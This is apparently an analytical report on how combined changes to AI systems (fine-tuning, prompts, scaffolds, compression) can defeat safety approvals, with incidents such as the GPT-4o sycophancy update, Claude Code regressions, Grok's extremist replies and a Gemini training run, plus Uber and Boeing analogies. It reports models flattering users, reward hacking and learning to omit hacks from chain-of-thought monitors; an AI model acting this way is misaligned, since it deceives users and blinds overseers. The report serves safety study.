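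The way text enters the prompt also matters. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers showed a model examples of harmful financial advice and then asked it unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers in 32.4% of scored responses when they presented the examples as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with 0.7% when they presented the same text as documents. The refund agent's risk might therefore change if its developer moved past cases from a document folder into the prompt as examples, even if the content stayed the same.

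In the largest study of scaffolding, the average effects were smaller. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and judgement of when to refuse. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. The first scaffold let the model reason in steps with simple tools, and the second had another copy of the model criticise its answer. The average safety rates with these two scaffolds were within two percentage points of the 75.9% rate for direct answers. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within that margin as equivalent.

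The third scaffold, *map-reduce*, splits a question into parts, has copies of the model answer each part, and combines the results. It lowered the average safety rate by 7.3 points. Part of this drop may reflect the test more than the model, because most of the questions were multiple-choice and the splitting step removed the options. When Gringras restored the options on a set of 200 questions, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none. A developer that adds such a scaffold has to check that its old test still measures the same thing.

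Compressing a model has mixed effects on safety. One method, *quantization*, stores the model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), two small Qwen models became slightly more compliant with unsafe requests on one benchmark, while a Llama model became less compliant. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes the findings on compression after training as inconclusive. It finds more consistent harm from methods that include compression during training.

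Some models consist of many small networks, called *experts*, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. The operator can also save money by using even fewer. In *SafeStart* (2026), going from eight experts to six left harmful compliance at 1.3%, while going down to two raised it to 31.6%. But nearly half of the answers that newly counted as harmful were degenerate text, and a second classifier measured a rise of only 1.5 points. The model had clearly changed, but whether it had become more dangerous or only less capable depends on which classifier is right.

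### Experiments that combine changes

At least six studies from 2026 vary two or more factors besides the choice of model, so they can show whether the effect of one factor depends on another. Five find some interaction and one finds no sign of it. In two of the five (Gringras; Cartagena and Teixeira), the interaction is mainly between one change and the choice of model, which matters whenever a supplier replaces the model in an existing product.

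These studies show that a system can pass a test after either of two changes alone and fail it after both. Five out of six is not an estimate of how often changes interact in practice, because researchers tend to study combinations that they expect to go wrong, and they test them with harmful requests or unusual training data. Nobody has tested a random sample of the updates that companies make. Even newer benchmarks mostly leave out combinations. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed ten models in 35 simulated workplaces where misconduct would benefit the agent. Each scenario contains one kind of threat to the agent, such as a planned shutdown, and the paper leaves the effect of several threats together to future work.

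The clearest example of two reasonable changes combining badly comes from chemistry. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four GPT models into five existing *harnesses*, which are scaffolds that give a model scientific tools and instructions. They tested each combination with 50 harmful requests, such as how to make a compound more toxic. In one test, an automated attacker reworded requests based on the model's previous answers. The table shows how often this attack succeeded against two of the models, alone and inside a harness called CACTUS.

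| Model | Without the harness | With CACTUS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 60% |

Suppose a laboratory had approved GPT-5.2 without a harness. Adding CACTUS would have made the system safer by this measure, and so would upgrading to GPT-5.5. Doing both would have left it no safer than before, and far less safe than the upgrade alone. The researchers tested each combination on 50 requests, and the reversal is too large to be explained by chance in which requests they chose, but they ran this attack only once per combination.

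Testing the full combination would not have been enough if the laboratory had used the wrong test. When Lee and colleagues made the same requests directly, CACTUS raised harmful compliance in GPT-5.5 by only 4 points. A harness called DrugAgent raised compliance with direct requests by 70 points in GPT-5.2 but did not change it in the newer GPT-6-Luna. Another harness, STELLA, left it unchanged or slightly lower in all four models. The researchers do not know which parts of the harnesses are responsible.

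Dubiński and colleagues combined fine-tuning with a change of prompt. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, then asked it general questions. Under the standard test, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they added a system prompt instructing the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with that prompt. For fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the rate rose from at most 2.1% to 31.2%.

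Neither change looks dangerous alone, and different teams at a company might make them. The team that fine-tunes the model would run the standard questions and see almost nothing wrong. The team that writes the prompt might test it on the old model and also see nothing wrong. The questions had nothing to do with code, so a tester would have little reason to try them in this format.

Attempts to repair the model reduced the problem but did not always remove it. Dubiński and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained only on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then appeared safe on the standard questions. With the coding prompt, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41%, a large improvement but still about ten times the rate without the prompt. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that harmful training data with little effect on its own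 can have a marked effect when a developer adds clean data.

Dubiński and colleagues also found combinations with little or no effect. Models trained on secure code stayed almost entirely aligned whichever prompt they received. When the training data presented insecure code as teaching material, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time under a prompt that mentioned teaching, while GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. Results can also differ between runs of the same training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Hitler, using a system prompt meant to contain the effect. Under a different prompt that asked for humor when roleplaying, some of the resulting models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of their answers. An approver who tested only one of these models would therefore learn little about how another would behave.

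In Gringras's study, the average effect of a scaffold hid opposite effects on different models. Map-reduce barely changed the average score on the flattery test, but it made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8 points on the same questions. A planned statistical test for this kind of difference ruled out equal effects across models. Effects also varied by type of question. Adding a critic made models slightly better at admitting that a passage did not contain the answer, but when the passage did contain it, their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A safeguard that helps with one part of a task can therefore reduce performance on another, and an average over the whole test may hide this.

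In another comparison, Gringras found almost no interaction between question format and answering method. Five models answered 220 questions, both as multiple-choice and in their own words. They answered either directly or through three copies that each saw the whole question, with a further call combining the copies' answers. The format affected the results, but the method made hardly any difference in either format. With multiple-choice questions, both methods gave 772 good answers out of 1,100. With free answers, the direct method gave 843 and the combined method 837.

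*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* is the only one of the six studies that found no interaction. The researchers tested whether compression has a different effect when the user disguises a harmful request by rewording it. None of their six comparisons showed a detectable difference. This is evidence that two plausible risks need not compound, but it covers only small models and the disguises in one benchmark.

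Cartagena and Teixeira ran their tests with and without a safeguard outside the model, software that blocks forbidden tool calls. Blocking reduced leaks of personal information in all six models but did not make any of them attempt fewer forbidden actions. If a developer later removed the software because no leaks had occurred, the attempts would start to succeed, much as they do in the refund agent with both changes.

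*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) suggests that stricter blocking can change how a model responds to its instructions. It describes two experiments on the same model and scenarios, one in which the system immediately blocked misaligned actions and one in which the feedback was weaker. Telling the agent that it would be liable for harm reduced misconduct in both, but the effects of some other instructions differed between them. Because the experiments were separate, comparing them gives weaker evidence than a design that varies everything at once.

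Some combinations are safer than their parts. *Q-realign* (2026) presents a form of quantization designed to restore the refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. Applying it to a model with 7 billion parameters takes less than 40 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. A developer that tested the model after fine-tuning but before compression might reject a system that would have been acceptable in its final form. With an ordinary compression method, the developer could instead approve a system that is unacceptable in its final form. In both cases, the developer would have tested a version that no customer will use.

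## Incidents in which several changes to a language model met

When an update to an AI product goes badly wrong, the company sometimes publishes an explanation. These explanations are weaker evidence than experiments because companies rarely test every combination of the changes afterwards. But the explanations describe products that people were using and changes that looked reasonable to the teams making them.

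### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

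OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company builds such updates. Engineers test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for launch. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them on matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The model's behaviour depends on the weight given to each signal.

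The April update included changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user also made it worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory generally increases sycophancy.

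An example with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 3 points below an honest one, and two changes to the training each raise the flattering answer's score by 2 points. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 1 point higher, so training favours it. With both, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher, so training favours that instead. The changes have additive effects on the score, but they interact in their effect on behaviour. A team testing one change would see a model that still behaves well, and might not notice how little margin remains.

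OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and does not give the weights of the signals or results for versions with only some of the changes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports a simpler diagnosis. OpenAI's teams blamed the training for giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. If that alone was enough to cause the incident, only one change in the bundle was at fault, and a better test of that change could have caught the problem. Both accounts could be true, because the ratings may have done serious harm only once other changes had weakened the primary signal, but the published evidence does not settle the matter.

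The incident suggests that testing the combination of changes is not enough, because the complete model went through OpenAI's launch process and passed. Its results on *offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

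The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of data that the new reward signal used. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, whether through good answers or flattery. A re-review therefore needs some evidence independent of what the developer trained the model to maximise.

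The people who tried the model by hand came closest to finding the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, for their newspaper investigation, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about the model's sycophancy.

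OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of its testers' impressions. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on OpenAI's account when it appeared, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is only qualitative, and said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Such tests were already feasible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

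By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' reactions that the update had failed. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version it restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company kept the March version because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

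The rollback therefore returned users to the previous version without establishing that it was acceptable. Comparing each update only with its predecessor has the same weakness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They do not tie these cases to one version, and the April update was in use for only a few days, so the cases are not evidence of what that bundle of changes did.

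A model can also be harder to withdraw once people are attached to it. When OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o, some users objected, partly because they found the company's newer model cold (Fortune, 2026). Their loyalty does not show that GPT-4o was safe, because it was popular partly for being agreeable.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI programming agent. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products, but not direct access to the models.

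| Change | Dates in force | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

In the first change, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change after users objected.

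The second change was meant to make resuming a session after an hour's break cheaper and quicker by deleting the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier decisions. The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more detail.

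Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests initially reproduced the problems.

The dates show that the three changes were never all in force together, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes them as overlapping. The first two coincided from 26 March to 7 April, so someone who resumed an old session during those days could have experienced both. The third began six days after Anthropic fixed the second. Much of what looked like one long decline was a succession of separate faults. Overlap makes faults harder to diagnose because complaints continue after the company removes one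 of them, but it does not show that either fault made the other worse.

The instruction to write less is a better candidate for a true interaction. Anthropic says the instruction damaged coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". The company had tested it for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called *ablation*. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

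Ablation measures an instruction's effect when the rest of the prompt is present. To demonstrate an interaction, Anthropic would also have to measure the instruction's effect without the other prompt changes and see whether the drop is smaller. It does not report that comparison. There is good evidence that the instruction was harmful in the prompt customers had, but the claim that it interacted with the other changes relies on the company's statement.

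The bug in the second change is a clearer case of one change altering the effect of another. Anthropic had separately changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, and this happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so its staff missed the bug even when they tested the public version. An unrelated internal experiment also made the bug harder to reproduce. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

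Interactions that hide a fault are a particular problem for approvals. An assessor who tested only sessions where the display change suppressed the bug would have missed it. If Anthropic had later undone the display change, the bug would have appeared in those sessions too. The assessor would have had no reason to expect a display change to affect the model's memory.

The Claude Code episode was a loss of quality, not a safety failure, so it provides little evidence of how often combined changes make a system dangerous. It provides more evidence of how well a developer's tests detect unwanted changes. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers have, and to put changes that might reduce the model's intelligence through a waiting period and a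 gradual rollout.

Anthropic had faced a similar problem in August and early September 2025, when users noticed that its Claude models were giving worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three independent faults in the company's infrastructure. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that these faults, too, looked like normal variation at first.

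### A training change that undermined a monitoring method

An approval can cover a safety method as well as a product. One such method is monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of misbehavior. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes a significant investment in this monitoring. The method depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing, and a change to the model's training can stop it from doing so, even if the monitor stays the same.

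*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, in one of its training runs, Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For instance, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

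The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

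The effect on a monitor can be roughly estimated by assuming that hacks increased by 26%, as the suspicious features did. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. The number of hacks that the model mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only those would conclude that hacking had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by about a quarter. A monitor that searched for hacking-related words would be even more misleading.

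Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate, which supports the view that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. However, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model, so the effect may differ in size in a full-scale run.

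The accident also fits the pattern of a harmful combination. Penalising shortcuts is a sensible aim, and letting a grader see the model's reasoning need not affect the model if the reasoning doesn't influence the score. Together, they can teach the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. A team that had already approved the monitor would have had no reason to recheck it unless the approval was explicitly conditional on how the model was trained. Retesting the monitor on old transcripts would not help, because those would come from a model that still described its shortcuts. Google detected the problem by comparing the reasoning with the solutions.

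Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google DeepMind is also preparing in case monitoring that reasoning stops working for other reasons. It expects to rely next on *AI control*, safeguards designed to limit the harm a model can do even if it is trying to evade them.

Evidence about a monitoring method can also emerge after a model's release. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. The model could more easily omit incriminating steps. The result is therefore a reason to reconsider how far to trust a monitor that reads its reasoning, even though neither the model nor the monitor has changed.

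### Grok and the case of a single change

A single change can also escape review. On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. According to xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat reproduces, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

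On that account, a single instruction caused the behaviour, not an interaction between changes, and a reviewer who read it could have rejected it without testing any combinations. The failure was in access control, meaning the rules on who can change the system. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts, adding checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and setting up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The incident also exposes a weakness in any approval that lapses when a recorded change meets some condition, because an unrecorded change would not prompt a re-review.

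A second incident, on 8 July 2025, is harder to classify. Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to code Grok relied on had restored retired instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Through ablations, xAI traced the behavior to three lines that instructed Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging, human way. As a result, Grok went along with users' extremism instead of refusing.

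xAI presented this as one faulty update, but it had also changed Grok's main instructions a few days earlier. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, the new version told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The retired lines may have been enough by themselves, or they may have had a stronger effect alongside the new one. xAI's statement does not say what each line did alone, or what happened with the retired lines but without the earlier change.

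Others doubted the explanation altogether. The historian Angus Johnston called it "easily falsified" in a report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI publishes Grok's prompts but discloses little about its training data or alignment methods. Outsiders therefore cannot check xAI's claim that the prompt was at fault and not the model.

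### What company accounts leave out

Companies know details of these incidents that outsiders cannot reconstruct, such as when each change took effect, which tests it passed and who raised concerns. The embarrassing parts of their accounts are the most credible, because OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that it had launched an update despite its testers' unease, and Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that a bug had passed all its reviews.

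The accounts are less reliable about causes. None of them reports the full set of results needed to measure an interaction, for each change alone and for the changes together. The company also has an interest in how people understand the failure. Saying that every change looked good alone is easier on the teams involved than saying that a particular team made a bad decision, and an isolated coding error is less damaging to the company than a flaw in the model.

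Outsiders can check some of this if they have enough data. Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ judges that these symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, although Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit. Anthropic did not address some other complaints from users. Some said that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and one reported that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

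Audits like Laurenzo's are possible because Claude Code's users can keep records of what the agent did. Such audits are harder when a fault affects many people slightly, or when the person affected never sees the system. For example, a job applicant whom an updated AI system rejects cannot compare its decision with the earlier version's. The known incidents are therefore biased towards faults that users can see and complain about. Google's training run is an exception, because the company found the problem by analysing its own data.

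The incidents in this section also exclude combined changes that caused no trouble. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and each often combined many minor adjustments. Most of these updates were not publicly rolled back, which suggests that combining changes is usually less harmful than the April case might imply. But the March version stayed in service even though it was sycophantic, so the lack of a rollback does not show that an update went well.

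The published incidents show that a bundle of changes can pass a serious launch process and still fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often bundles fail. For that, researchers would need a list of all of a company's releases, including the uneventful ones, with the changes in each and the results of the same tests before and after. They could then compare releases with many changes to releases with one.

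## Accidents and suspended approvals in automated driving and aviation

Official inquiries can establish causes more fully than company accounts because investigators obtain records, interview staff and test what would have happened if one decision had been different. Inquiries into a fatal test-car crash and two airliner crashes show how separate decisions can remove protections that other decisions relied on. Two other cases, involving Tesla and Cruise, show what can happen when an organisation withdraws an approval.

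### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's experimental driving system was in control, and an Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

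Three decisions by Uber had made the car depend heavily on that one operator.

| Decision | Uber's reason | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking in automated mode | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands | An independent system that could warn the operator and brake |
| Delay braking for one second in an emergency, and never brake hard merely to soften a crash | False alarms could cause needless, extreme manoeuvres | An immediate response by Uber's own software |
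| Use one operator instead of two | A new tablet made note-taking easier, and Uber could run more cars | A second person to spot hazards and keep the first one alert |

Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, and ignored her earlier movements whenever the classification changed, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second without braking or alerting the operator. By then it could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

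Each decision was easier to defend while the other protections were in place. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay in braking might be technically reasonable in an experimental system that makes mistakes. But the delay relied on an attentive person to act in the meantime, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed that the operator wasn't paying attention. The remaining operator also had more to do, because she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video.

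The NTSB also points to research on *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. The better the automation, the less likely they are to notice a failure. Improving the software can therefore make human monitoring less reliable, even if the person's instructions stay the same.

Tests suggest that restoring one protection could have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, found in a track test that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly. The NTSB also estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four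 seconds to react and prevent the crash. Losing either Volvo's braking or the operator's attention was therefore most dangerous when the other was also missing.

No official approval lapsed when Uber removed these protections. The modified Volvo still met every applicable federal safety standard, because none required automatic emergency braking, and Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but Uber had moved to a single operator only about five months before the crash, so any earlier trips were evidence about a different configuration.

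After the crash, Uber resolved the technical conflict that had led it to switch off Volvo's braking system. It changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's system could stay on, and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command would take priority. It also removed the one-second delay, restored the second operator and limited tests to 25 mph.

### The growth of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

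Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the MAX in 2017 by amending the existing 737 certificate. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

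After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces how MCAS changed. Boeing had used an earlier version, which differed in important ways, on a tanker aircraft. It first added MCAS to the MAX to meet handling requirements in tight, high-speed turns. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably when it was near a *stall*, in which the wings lose lift, so it extended MCAS to low speeds.

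Boeing also made the low-speed version more powerful, raising the limit on each activation from about 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement to about 2.5. The high-speed version had needed both a high *angle of attack* (the angle at which the wings meet the air) and high acceleration, which are signs of a steep turn. At low speeds, a single angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS. The review's chair, Christopher Hart, described a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

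Boeing did not redo the safety work to match. The reviewers found gaps in several assessments:

- Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary system safety assessment to describe the extension to low speeds.
- It did not consistently update the hazard assessment, which classifies how serious each failure would be.
- Nobody evaluated the possible effects in the cockpit or identified how the changes might add to the pilots' workload.
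- Boeing reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without checking in enough detail that they still applied.

Raising the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the aircraft's safety depend much more on how quickly pilots reacted. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so an unwanted activation would have stopped after about two seconds under the lower limit, even if the pilot did nothing, but could continue for about nine seconds under the higher one. MCAS could then activate again. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction, when the stabilizer would have moved just over one degree, which Boeing considered manageable.

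The reviewers found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. In the accidents, the crews also faced several problems at once.

The reviewers also questioned how Boeing calculated the risk. The probability of a "hazardous" MCAS failure could be no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly. With that factor, a failure probability of one in 10,000 was low enough. The reviewers considered this use of the factor non-standard because they understood it as a way to help engineers choose test flights. Any such factor would also have to be recalculated when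 a function starts operating in more conditions.

The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed from the previous 737. Certification covered changes and the areas they affected, and the sensors fell into neither category. But MCAS now relied on them, so a faulty sensor could have much worse consequences. The reviewers recommended that regulators also examine *areas affecting a change*, such as an old component that a new function depends on.

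The FAA was poorly placed to notice any of this. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents and given information to separate groups at the agency. The FAA initially kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. Because MCAS was removed from the draft pilots' manual, the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the system.

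Boeing and the FAA could partly defend their decisions. The reviewers found that both had followed the existing rules when they decided that the MAX did not need a new certificate. Boeing's assumptions about pilots came from FAA guidance, and the review found no concerns with the high-speed version of MCAS in normal operation. Boeing also maintained that pilots could handle an unwanted MCAS activation with the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The FAA's emergency directive after the first crash relied on the same procedure but did not prevent the second crash.

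Congressional investigators were more critical. The final House report, which the committee's Democratic majority staff prepared, blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (quoted in House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). It also concluded that the crashes "were not the result of a singular failure" (quoted in Levin, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, 2020). The two inquiries are compatible because Boeing and the FAA could follow the rules on which certificate to use and still fail to assess the whole aircraft properly.

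In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. They must also report later design changes that would materially alter that information. The Act gives the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and bans interference with their work. If these duties had applied to the MAX, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA about the expansion of MCAS, although the agency would still have needed to recognise its significance.

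### Tesla's removal of radar

Unlike a permit, a safety rating is usually not required for a company to keep selling a product, but it is also based on tests of one configuration.

In May 2021, Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar. Their driver-assistance features, including automatic emergency braking, relied on cameras instead. Tesla limited some features during the transition, for example by lowering the maximum speed for automatic steering and requiring a longer following distance.

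The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, stopped listing four recommended safety technologies for the new cars, including forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking. This did not affect the cars' crash-test star ratings, which measure how well a car protects people in a collision. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the magazine *Consumer Reports* also suspended their top safety designations for the Model 3, pending tests of the new version.

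These organisations withdrew their endorsements because their evidence came from cars with radar, although none had shown that the cars without it were less safe. They suspended only the ratings that depended on radar. The institute then tested the camera-only system and restored its award within weeks, and *Consumer Reports* also restored its recommendation.

The case provides little evidence about combined changes. Tesla had replaced one source of information with another and adjusted the software to match, and the raters tested the result as a whole.

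### The suspension of Cruise's driverless permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which also hit her. The Cruise vehicle stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

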